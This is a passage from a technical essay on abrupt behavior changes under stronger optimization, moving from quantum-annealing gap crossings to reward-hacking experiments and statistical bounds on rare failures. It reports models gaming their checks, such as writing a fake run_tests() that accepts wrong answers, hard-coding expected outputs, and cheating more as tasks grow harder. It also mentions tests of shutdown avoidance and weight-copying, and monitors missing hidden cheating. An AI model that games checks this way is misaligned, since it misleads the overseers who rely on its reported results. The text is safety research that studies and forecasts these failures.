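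At the crossing, the machine has to move from one string to the other by quantum tunneling. The two lowest energies don't quite meet, and the time the operator must take grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between them. The field flips one bit at a time, so moving between strings that differ in n bits takes n flips, each contributing a factor of roughly h to the gap. The gap therefore shrinks exponentially with n. At h = 0.5, it is of the order of 0.001 for 10 flips and 10⁻¹⁸ for 60. If the operator goes too fast, the machine stays near the old string, like the climber who remained on a peak after a distant one became higher.

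Amin and Choi tested this on a graph with 15 vertices. The task was to choose a set of vertices, no two of them joined, with the greatest total weight. The best choice is six vertices of weight 1, but there are 27 locally best choices, each made up of three heavier vertices. *Avoid First Order Quantum Phase Transition by Changing Problem Hamiltonians* (Choi, 2010) reports how the smallest gap changes with the weight of the heavier vertices. In the table, the run starts at 0 and ends at 1.

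| Weight of each heavier vertex | Total of the local choices (best is 6) | Where the gap is smallest | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 1.7 | 5.1 | 0.52 | 0.0003 |
| 1.8 | 5.4 | 0.63 | 0.00001 |
| 1.9 | 5.7 | 0.78 | 0.00000004 |

As the local choices get closer to the best one, the smallest gap comes later and shrinks by a factor of more than ten million. The last increase in weight, from 1.8 to 1.9, would multiply the time needed by about 60,000.

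### Do the crossings crowd towards the end?

Altshuler, Krovi and Roland (2009), in *Anderson localization casts clouds over adiabatic quantum optimization*, argued that large random problems nearly always have such crossings, and that the crossings occur near the end of the run. Their test case was exact cover, a puzzle with N bits and a list of clauses. Each clause names three bits, exactly one of which must be 1. A string that satisfies every clause has zero cost.

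The argument starts with a puzzle that has two solutions differing in a large share of their bits. Both have zero energy without the field, but the field lowers their energies by slightly different amounts. About N local terms contribute to this difference. They are as likely to be positive as negative, so most of them cancel, leaving a total proportional to √N. The first terms that differ between solutions are proportional to λ⁴, where λ is the field strength, so the energy difference grows as √N · λ⁴.

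Adding a clause that rules out the lower-energy solution gives that solution a penalty of 1 or 4, so it can't be the best at zero field. But it still has the lower energy wherever √N · λ⁴ is larger than the penalty, so the two solutions must switch order at some weaker field. The field strength below which this happens shrinks as N^(−1/8), and in this sense the crossings move slowly towards the end of the run as puzzles grow. With the constant that Altshuler and colleagues fitted, this threshold is about 0.5 for 100,000 bits and 0.2 for 100 million.

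The gap also shrinks faster than exponentially, because a larger puzzle has more bits to flip and a weaker field to flip them. Many other strings have energies close enough to cross, so Altshuler and colleagues expected a series of crossings and almost no chance of avoiding them all. They argued that the merely polynomial shrinking suggested by simulations with up to about 120 bits would not last.

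Knysh and Smelyanskiy (2010), in *On the relevance of avoided crossings away from quantum critical point*, found a flaw in the argument. The argument treats the two competing solutions as typical, but the machine is always in the lowest-energy solution, and a random puzzle has exponentially many solutions. Two typical solutions differ in energy by about √N · λ⁴. The lowest and the next lowest differ by only about λ⁴, however large N is, because so many solutions have energies near the minimum. A new clause therefore leads to a crossing only when λ is around 1, where the approximation may break down.

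The number of solutions grows as about exp(0.021N), from about 67 at N = 200 to about a billion at N = 1,000. Altshuler and colleagues stopped their numerical check at 200 bits, where the crowding barely shows. Here small tests were misleading in the other direction, because they seemed to confirm a failure that larger puzzles don't support. Knysh and Smelyanskiy rejected the mechanism but drew no conclusion about whether the method would succeed on large problems.

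Choi replied that the engineer can choose the energy function. Many functions have the same best string, since the penalty for choosing two joined vertices, for example, can take any value that is large enough. By rescaling the weights on the 15-vertex graph, Choi prevented the jump and made the smallest gap much larger without changing the problem. The drawback is that the machine may have to set its fields and couplings more precisely. The example shows that when one energy function fails, another for the same problem may not, though one small graph can't show that such a redesign always works.

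Dickson and Amin (2010) extended this reply in *Does Adiabatic Quantum Optimization Fail for NP-complete Problems?*, showing that for problems like Choi's there is always some path from the strong field to the final energy function without such crossings. *Elimination of Perturbative Crossings in Adiabatic Quantum Optimization* (2011) gives a method that removes them for all NP-complete problems, a large family of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. It stresses that removing the crossings doesn't prove the machine is fast, since something else could slow it down.

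One such obstacle comes much earlier in the run. In *First-order transitions and the performance of quantum algorithms in random optimization problems*, Jörg, Krzakala and colleagues (2009) studied random puzzles in which each clause fixes whether the number of ones among three bits is odd or even. The state jumped from the spread-out mixture to low-cost strings at a field strength of about 1, and the average gap shrank roughly as exp(−0.081N). They found this jump in almost every puzzle, even very small ones, so small tests do reveal it.

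### Predicting where a crossing comes

Werner, García-Sáez and Estarellas (2023), in *Bounding first-order quantum phase transitions in adiabatic quantum computing*, derive limits on where a late crossing can fall. Consider a group of strings that tie for second place, and let D be how much more they cost than the best string. For each string in the group, find the share of its one-flip neighbors that also belong to the group. Let a be the average share and b the largest. In their approximation, the crossing comes at a point s between

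a/(a + D) and b/(b + D)

where s runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If a is 0.2, b is 0.3 and D is 0.1, the crossing lies between 0.67 and 0.75. Reducing D to 0.01 moves it to between 0.95 and 0.97.

The machine jumps from the group to the best string only if it has already settled on the group by then. The energy of the spread-out mixture crosses that of the best string at 1/(1 + the average cost above the best), which is 0.5 if that average is 1. With D = 0.1, the machine settles on the group first and has to jump later. With D = 0.5, the limits are 0.29 and 0.38, so it goes straight to the best string. An engineer could use these formulas to design a better run, but would first need to know the rivals' costs and how the rivals are connected.

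*Computational Bottlenecks of Quantum Annealing* (Knysh, 2015) estimates how many late crossings a typical problem has, using a simplified model whose energies can be calculated. The model looks much the same at every scale, so the expected number of crossings between two field strengths depends only on their ratio. For a problem of N bits, the total is about 0.15 ln N, which reaches 1 at about 1,000 bits and 2 at about 600,000. The field strengths at successive crossings have a roughly constant ratio, so the crossings bunch up near zero field. But the later jumps are shorter and easier, because the strings with the lowest costs resemble each other. According to *A NASA Perspective on Quantum Computing* (2017), the running time should therefore grow polynomially for small problems and exponentially once the expected number of hard crossings passes one, so tests on small problems alone would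 give no reason to expect the change.

For one version of the method, calculating the position of the crossing is a hard problem. In *Unstructured Adiabatic Quantum Optimization*, Braida, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) study a machine with a single crossing and a simpler starting energy function. It can find the best of 2ⁿ strings in roughly 2^(n/2) time, but only if the operator slows down at the right moment, which requires knowing the crossing's position to within about 2^(−n/2). They proved that a fast way to estimate the position even roughly would also give a fast way to solve every NP-complete problem. A fast way to estimate it almost exactly would also allow counting the solutions, which is thought to be harder still. These results concern the worst case. A conventional quantum computer can match the machine's speed without locating any crossing.

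## Experiments on proxy objectives under increasing optimization

Nobody can yet calculate where a neural network's behavior will switch, so researchers run experiments. They choose a proxy with known faults, train systems on it with increasing optimization power, and record both the proxy score and the true value.

### Agents in four simulated environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulators. The agents controlled cars on a highway, a city's COVID restrictions, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies, trained agents on them, and scored the agents by the true reward. They mainly varied network size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

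| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell with size | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
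| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival with few shots, not points | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk, not cost | Yes | No |

In the traffic task with the average-speed proxy, the agent controls some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. Suppose ten highway cars travel at 20 meters per second while an eleventh car is stopped on the ramp. If the eleventh car merges, it averages 12 and the others slow to 18. The average speed of all eleven cars is 17.5 with the merge and 18.2 without it, so staying on the ramp scores higher on the proxy. If merging slowed the others only to 19, the average with the merge would be 18.4, and merging would score higher.

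The larger COVID networks imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward also counts political cost, which is high when a government restricts people who see no sign of an outbreak. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more of the drug. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, their treatment cost the patient more overall. The true reward fell in this task without a sudden shift.

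The count of five failures depends on how optimization power increases. The table covers changes in network size, and it lists no fall in true reward for the Riverraid proxy that undervalues smooth movement. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on that proxy for more steps, the true reward rose and then fell.

### Where the proxy score leapt and where it stayed flat

Pan and colleagues report that the proxy score rose rapidly at the four sudden shifts, as the true reward dropped. An exact optimizer whose set of options grows smoothly wouldn't produce such a leap in the proxy score, because its best score changes continuously even when its best solution jumps.

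A network may need a minimum size before it can represent the new policy, just as plan B in the earlier example needed a tool. Or small networks may be able to represent it but get stuck on the old policy during training, while the extra dimensions of a larger network let training escape. The second explanation seems more likely for the traffic agent, because keeping a car still takes very little computation. Training a small network to imitate the large one would have helped settle this. If the small network matched the large one's proxy score, it was big enough to represent the new policy. The leap could also be a steep but continuous rise that didn't show up because the tested network sizes were too far apart.

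The proxy gave no such signal in two other experiments. In the traffic environment, Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size, then reduced the step size. In the COVID environment, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population. In both cases, the proxy score stayed roughly flat while the true reward fell, though only slightly for COVID. These results are closer to what the theory predicts near a tie, where policies with almost equal proxy scores can differ widely in true value.

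Across 30 runs of each policy, proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most tasks where hacking occurred, so the proxies weren't obviously bad. Among the environments tested, only the average-speed proxy was negatively correlated with the true reward.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy from a small or medium-sized network. On the COVID task, one detector ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one 88% of the time, but another did so only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one task. These figures are rough, since the COVID set had only 13 policies.

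### How sharp were the shifts?

The experiments are too coarse to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. The detection test used 10 to 23 policies per task, after Pan and colleagues left out those they found ambiguous. If the full sweeps were about that dense and evenly spaced, each network would have been between 1.2 and 2.8 times as large as the one before. A smooth change within one such step would look like a jump.

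Pan and colleagues also don't state how many random seeds they used at each size. A seed sets the random numbers in a training run, so different seeds can lead to different policies. Suppose the chance that a run ends in the bad policy rises steadily across five sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With one run at each size, there is a 57% chance of seeing only good policies up to some size and only bad ones after it, which would look like a sharp threshold even though there isn't one.

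The evidence that the car's behavior changes is stronger than the evidence that it changes sharply. Merging and waiting forever are different solutions, no matter how many model sizes separate them.

### How often does a random proxy fail?

Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be faulty, so five failures out of nine doesn't tell us how often proxies fail in general. In theory, almost any imperfect proxy can fail. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if some policy change raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. It proves that if the agent may use any policy, including randomized ones, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. The proof shows that a harmful change exists, but doesn't show that an optimizer will make it.

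In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimizing a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. They generated small decision processes, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each process they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and mixed in more and more of the other to make a series of ten proxies. They then computed the agent's policy at 27 levels of randomness, using two softmax-like rules, with less randomness meaning more optimization. In 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, the true reward was lower at full optimization than at some earlier level.

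This percentage includes drops of any size, gradual or sudden, so it doesn't measure how often jumps occur. It also depends on the mix of proxies, since a series with more proxies close to the true reward would have produced fewer drops.

### The polytope of policies

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops geometrically. They represent a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The lists for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. The expected total reward is linear in these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and the best policy is the corner furthest in that direction.

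An optimizer that starts inside the polytope and follows the steepest ascent moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. During this stage, both the proxy and the true reward rise if the angle between them is less than 90°. At the face, the optimizer has to turn and move along it, and the true reward may then fall.

In two dimensions, let the proxy point straight up and the true reward point 60° to the right of it. Inside the polytope, each unit moved upward adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. Suppose the optimizer then meets an edge whose perpendicular points 30° to the right of vertical. Moving up along this edge also means moving left, so each unit now adds 0.5 to the proxy but subtracts 0.5 from the true reward. If the true reward had pointed only 20° to the right, moving along the edge would have increased it.

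With each turn, the proxy gain per unit of distance falls or stays the same. Karwowski and colleagues use this in an early-stopping rule. The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimizer stops when the next step's proxy gain, divided by the distance the policy moves, falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. That length is 1 in the example, so with θ = 60° the threshold is 0.87 and the optimizer stops at the edge, where the gain per unit of distance is 0.5. With θ = 20° the threshold is 0.34 and the optimizer continues, which is safe because no true reward within 20° of the proxy would fall along that edge.

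The rule therefore checks for large changes in behavior that bring little proxy gain. The switch at a Maxwell point is an extreme case, since the optimizer moves to a distant solution for almost no gain. Tracking how far the policy has moved, along with the proxy score, could catch a switch that the score alone would miss.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it often gave up much of the reward that further optimization would have gained. The average loss ranged from about 10% in the random networks, where half of the runs lost almost nothing, to 44% in grids with a cliff that the agent could fall off. These losses occur because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the allowed angle θ would fall, even if the actual true reward would keep rising. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Estimating the frequencies also takes a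 lot of computation for large systems, and Karwowski and colleagues didn't test the rule on neural networks.

### What the "snap" refers to

In an example with two states and two actions, Karwowski and colleagues describe the policy as snapping to a different endpoint. The snap happens when they compare different proxies, as the angle between the proxy and the true reward passes a critical value, not as optimization power increases.

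In the two-dimensional example, we can keep the true reward fixed and gradually turn the proxy away from it. When the angle between them passes 30°, the best policy under the proxy switches from the right-hand end of the edge to the left-hand end. If the edge is 2 units long, an exact optimizer loses one point of true reward as the angle goes from 29° to 31°. Xu's theorem describes the same kind of jump, in which a small change to the reward changes which policy is best.

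If the proxy stays fixed, more optimization power moves the policy along the edge without a jump, because some randomness always remains. At 31° the two ends differ in proxy score by only 0.035, so the policy moves far towards the left end only when very little randomness remains. These experiments show that true reward often starts to fall under stronger optimization, but they don't show it dropping suddenly.

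### Smooth curves for language models

Gao and colleagues studied the same question in language models in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, rather than human judgments, as the true value. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, then optimized a language model against each of these proxies.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in true value was close to

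d(α − βd) for best-of-n

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise to a single peak and then fall, the shape that the theorem of Khalaf and colleagues was meant to guarantee.

The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.00, at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 draws. It is 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000, and it would reach zero at about 24 million draws. With reinforcement learning, the gain reaches zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. The KL divergence there is 7.4 times its value at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

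Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Its constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so they could predict the height of the peak for other proxies. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and exploited the proxy by about the same amount. This differs from what Pan and colleagues found in their simulators, although Gao and colleagues compared only two model sizes.

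*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit these methods, with about half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

### Why the averages look smooth

Best-of-n can't produce a sudden drop in average true value, because a single extra draw rarely replaces the current best. The 1,001st draw changes the average by at most about 0.1% of the full range of true values.

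Even a complete switch to another basin would look gradual on a graph of true value against d. If a basin has a base probability of one in 30,000, its share of the winners rises from 1% at about n = 300 (d = 2.2) to 99% at about n = 138,000 (d = 3.3). The curve would bend gently downwards over this range, even though each answer comes from one basin or the other.

Averaging over prompts smooths the curve further. Suppose the answers to 1,000 prompts each jump from a true value of 1 to 0, at points spread evenly along the range of optimization power. The average then falls in steps of 0.001, which look like a straight line. (The same reasoning, applied to whole tasks, is one argument for expecting early warnings of failure.) An average of 0.9 could mean that every answer is slightly worse or that a tenth of them are worthless. Plotting each prompt's score separately would show which.

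The successful prediction at n = 60,000 still rules out a much worse basin taking over most prompts between 1,000 and 60,000 draws, beyond what the formula already predicted, because the average would then have fallen below the curve. It doesn't rule out rarer basins. Gao and colleagues also warn that more capable models might deliberately manipulate the proxy, which could cause phase changes that break the trends.

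### When language models start to cheat

More recent experiments often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. A model can then earn the full reward either by solving the problem or by exploiting a flaw in the check, and researchers can count how often it does each.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but didn't show the function, so the model could write its own version that accepted a wrong answer. In the other runs, the model could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt.

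They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. A model that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. Even with the same starting model, the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem could all change when onset occurred. For example, raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 64 could make it happen earlier.

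This may be because sampling more attempts per problem makes a training step more likely to include a hack. If one attempt in a thousand is a hack and each step covers 16 problems, the chance that a step includes at least one hack is 23% with 16 attempts per problem and 64% with 64 attempts per problem.

The training method then amplifies rare successes. It takes each attempt's score, subtracts the average score for all attempts at the same problem, and divides the result by their standard deviation. If half the attempts succeed, each success gets a training signal of 1. A single success gets 3.9 in 16 attempts and 7.9 in 64. On a problem that the model can't solve without hacking, that single success may be a hack. Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders. They suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training,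 when correct solutions are too rare to outweigh the hacks.

Their results also show how much the onset depends on the random seed. They ran eight training recipes ten times each and repeatedly split the runs into two groups of five. The typical onset differed between the two groups by 24% on average, and by 45% for one recipe. If five runs are too few to locate the onset precisely, a single run at each network size is weak evidence for a sharp threshold like those Pan and colleagues reported.

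Deng and colleagues built a simulator that did better than five real runs. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and it learns from past runs how success on one problem changes behavior on others. After fitting it to ten runs of the small model, they predicted the large model's typical onset with an average error of 11%. They also used it to choose four new orders for the problems. In real training, onset came almost twice as late with the new orders as with four standard ones, so the number of training steps is a poor measure of how close a model is to switching. The simulator needs reference runs and a detector for the hack, so it can't predict a kind of hack that nobody has seen.

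### How sudden is the onset?

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight models on a proxy and kept the true reward hidden from training. Only two learned to hack when reinforcement learning started from the original models. When the models were first fine-tuned on examples, they began reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero but learned to exploit the proxy within 100 steps. Two of them reached peak hacking rates between 80% and 90%. Hacking emerged when the true reward leveled off or fell. Where it leveled off, a simple explanation is that the honest plan's score stopped improving and the hack's score overtook it.

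Deng and colleagues cite this result and Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning as evidence that training can find hacks that are rare at first and amplify them rapidly.

Rapid growth can still leave time to react. Suppose a model hacks in 0.1% of its attempts and the odds double every ten steps. The rate reaches 1% at step 33, 3% at step 50, 50% at step 100 and 99% at step 166. A developer who checked 1,000 attempts at step 50 would expect to find about 30 hacks, well before onset. This warning is useful only if the developer can recognize the hack and checks often enough. A developer who checked only steps 0 and 150 would see the rate go from 0.1% to 97%.

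The rate of cheating doesn't always rise steadily. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found three phases when it trained two models on programming problems. For about the first ten steps, the models tried to cheat and failed. They then went back to honest attempts, with limited success on harder problems, until about step 25, when they began to cheat successfully. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models. The failed attempts were an early warning, but a developer who saw at step 15 that they had stopped might have concluded that training had fixed the problem.

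### Larger models sometimes cheat less

In the simulators of Pan and colleagues, larger networks often scored lower on the true reward. Several experiments from 2026 found the opposite. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of different sizes to answer questions about images. Hacking declined with size, but even with the better of two reward designs, the model with 32 billion parameters hacked 11.9% of the time.

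*SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents large programs to write and compared their scores on validation tests and held-out tests. All the models did about equally well on the validation tests, but the less capable ones did much worse on the held-out tests. As in two of Pan and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score was flat while true value varied, but here true value was higher for the more capable systems. The gap between the two scores also grew with the size of the program.

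Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games and found that most cheated more as the games got harder. A more capable model finds the same task easier, so it has less to gain from cheating. When the models kept a memory between games, those that had cheated tended to cheat again, which resembles hysteresis.

In the two-plan example, plan B overtakes plan A because its score grows faster with capability. Once capability passes the point where the plans score equally, the system starts cheating if B is the hack and stops cheating if B is the honest solution. The theory predicts that a switch can happen, but which plan benefits more from extra capability depends on the task. A system could also stop using a crude hack when it becomes able to solve the task, then later switch to a better hack.

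### Why comparing released models doesn't settle the question

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for many released models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

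Plotting these models' cheating against their capability would not isolate the effect of optimization power, because the models also differ in their training data, their reward functions and how hard their developers worked to prevent cheating. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in the ranking, which suggests that developers influence the results. Gray Swan, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says models often learn to cheat in training, when they earn rewards for passing a check without doing the task. Two equally capable models could therefore behave very differently if one trained on checks that were easier to cheat.

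Measured rates also depend on how well testers detect cheating. In its own evaluations, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for actions that broke the rules or went beyond the task's scope. It treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. If more capable models hide their cheating better, a lower measured rate for them could partly reflect missed cases.

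The tracker helps people choose a model because it measures how the finished product behaves. To isolate the effect of optimization power, testers would need several versions from the same training run, with the same reward and the same tests, and usually only the developer has these versions.

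## What tests on a weaker optimizer establish about a stronger one

A developer who has tested a system at low optimization power and found nothing harmful can't predict from those tests alone how it will behave at higher power. The agent with three payments, for example, made the same choice at every planning horizon from 17 to 1,000 steps but switched at about 1,430. The developer also needs a limit on how far extra power can change the system's choices. Best-of-n has a simple limit of this kind.

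### Clean samples

Suppose n samples from the base distribution contain nothing harmful. If a harmful basin has probability p, all n samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the 3 is ln 20). A higher p would make a clean result even less likely, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit on p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without a death, for example, the death rate could still be as high as 1%.

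The rule assumes independent trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. A developer who draws 100 replies to each of 100 prompts has 10,000 replies. But if the harmful basin exists for only some prompts, the relevant n may be the 100 prompts, and up to 3% of all prompts could have such a basin. The rule also assumes that the checker catches every harmful reply. If it misses half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

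Picking the best of m draws multiplies the probability of getting a solution from any given group by at most m. After n clean samples, best-of-m therefore picks something harmful with probability at most about 3m/n. The probability comes close to that limit when the harmful solutions score higher than all the others. To bring the limit down to 1%, the developer needs about 300 clean samples for each of the m draws, which is 19,200 for best-of-64 and 18 million for best-of-60,000.

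Testing at a higher strength takes just as much sampling. Going from best-of-k to best-of-m multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most m/k, so 300m/k clean runs at strength k give the same 1% guarantee. Each run takes k draws, so the total is still 300m draws. For m = 1,000, the developer can check 300,000 single draws or the winners of 300 full-strength runs. The second option leaves far less to read but requires running the strong optimizer, which is reasonable for text that someone reads before anyone uses it, but riskier for an agent that acts.

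Developers can also estimate the average true value at strength m from single draws, by giving a draw at percentile u a weight of m·uᵐ⁻¹. The HedgeTune algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues uses this weighting. When m is large, nearly all the weight falls on a few top-scoring replies. One of their experiments had 12,600 scored replies to each of 800 prompts. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 12,600 replies to a prompt are equivalent to about 250 equally weighted ones at m = 100, and only about 25 at m = 1,000.

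Softmax has a similar limit if the scores are bounded. When they all lie between 0 and 1, softmax multiplies any solution's probability by at most exp(β). This factor is about 148 at β = 5, so a 1% guarantee requires about 44,500 clean samples. If there is no bound on how far a rare solution can outscore the rest, there is no limit on how much softmax can multiply its probability.

Training is harder to bound because it changes the base distribution. Best-of-1,000 can't raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion solution above one in a million, but a training run that happens to find that solution can reward it until it becomes the model's usual answer. In the earlier example, the odds of a hack doubled every ten steps, so the hacking rate rose from 0.1% to 50% in 100 steps. Ruling out a starting rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 samples with no hacks. Three million such samples would rule out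 a rate above 0.0001%, but a model starting at that rate would reach 50% only 100 steps later. Samples from one stage of training therefore can't limit how common a behavior could be at a later stage unless something restricts how much the model changes in between.

### Forecasting from the tail

A sample with no failures can still contain information about how likely a failure was. A model that refuses a dangerous request might have had one chance in a hundred of complying, or one in a trillion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate these chances and use them to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

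For each query, the method measures an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behavior, and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics in which the tails of many different distributions approach one of three standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel shape, gives a straight line here.

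If the line continues, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of a third gives 6.1 for the worst query in 10,000, which is a probability of 0.2%, and one more gives 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, which is 1.7%.

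The first tests used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries, fitted the line using 100 to 1,000 of them, and forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. In most of these misses, both the forecast and the true probability must have been very small, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

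Underestimates are the dangerous errors. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of using only the top ten.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of that answer. In a smaller test, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In that test, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

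Another set of tests used multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy the model's own weights elsewhere. The queries were 100,000 different system prompts, which are instructions that set a model's role. The forecasts had an average error of 5 percentage points. Forecasts matter most when no prompt in the evaluation has pushed the probability of that option past 50%. In those cases the error was 14 points, modestly better than the log-normal method's 18.

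The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would require generating that many. When they used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write test queries, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew with the length of the forecast.

The method works when the worst queries at large scale are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the evaluation. Suppose that, in the example above, one query in 50,000 uses an unrelated trick that succeeds 90% of the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including no such query, in which case the trick doesn't affect the fitted line. The forecast for 100,000 queries is then still 1.7%, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of them uses the trick. Jones and colleagues acknowledge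 that an evaluation may be too small to show the extreme tail. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, which stops being true if attackers adapt to the model.

Developers can instead search for the failure directly, by optimizing prompts or fine-tuning the model to produce it. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to matter, and can miss real ones if developers search in the wrong place or the optimization gets stuck at a local optimum.

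The forecast also covers only one type of optimization power. Looking for the worst of n queries is best-of-n with the elicitation probability as the score, so the forecast describes a stronger search for bad prompts against a fixed model, and a more capable model would need a new evaluation.

### Strong concavity

Neither of these methods can rule out a distant basin that the tests never reached, but an assumption about the shape of the objective can. An objective is *strongly concave* with constant μ if its slope along any straight line falls by at least μ for every unit traveled. Let L be the most that the slope at any fixed point can change per unit of the parameter t. If the option space is convex and does not change with t, the best solution moves by at most L/μ per unit of t.

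To see why, let x₁ and x₂ be the best solutions at t₁ and t₂, and suppose neither is at the edge of the option space, so the slope at each is zero. Hold the parameter at t₁ and travel from x₁ to x₂. The slope starts at zero and must change by at least μ times the distance. But the slope at x₂ is zero when the parameter is t₂, so at t₁ it can't be larger than L times |t₁ − t₂|. Therefore

distance from x₁ to x₂ ≤ (L/μ) × |t₁ − t₂|

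For the score t·x − 5x², the slope in x is t − 10x, so μ is 10 and L is 1. A developer who finds the best solution at t = 1 knows that the best solution at t = 3 is at most 0.2 away from it.

The bound fails if the option space changes too. In an example from Still, the best solution is the allowed point closest to (t, 2), where the first coordinate can't exceed 1 and the second can't exceed 2t. L and μ are both 2, so the bound would let the best solution move at most one unit per unit of t. But as t goes from 0 to 1, the second limit rises and the best solution moves from (0, 0) to (1, 2), a distance of 2.24. For a valid bound, the developer would also need to know how fast the limits move.

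Measuring the curvature around the current solution supports predictions only within that solution's basin, so it can't rule out a jump to another peak. In the two-peak example, the score is −(x² − 1)² + t(x + 2), and at t = 0 the left peak has a curvature of −8. Since L is 1, that peak moves by about an eighth of a unit per unit of t, but the best solution jumps two units at t = 0, from the left peak to the right one.

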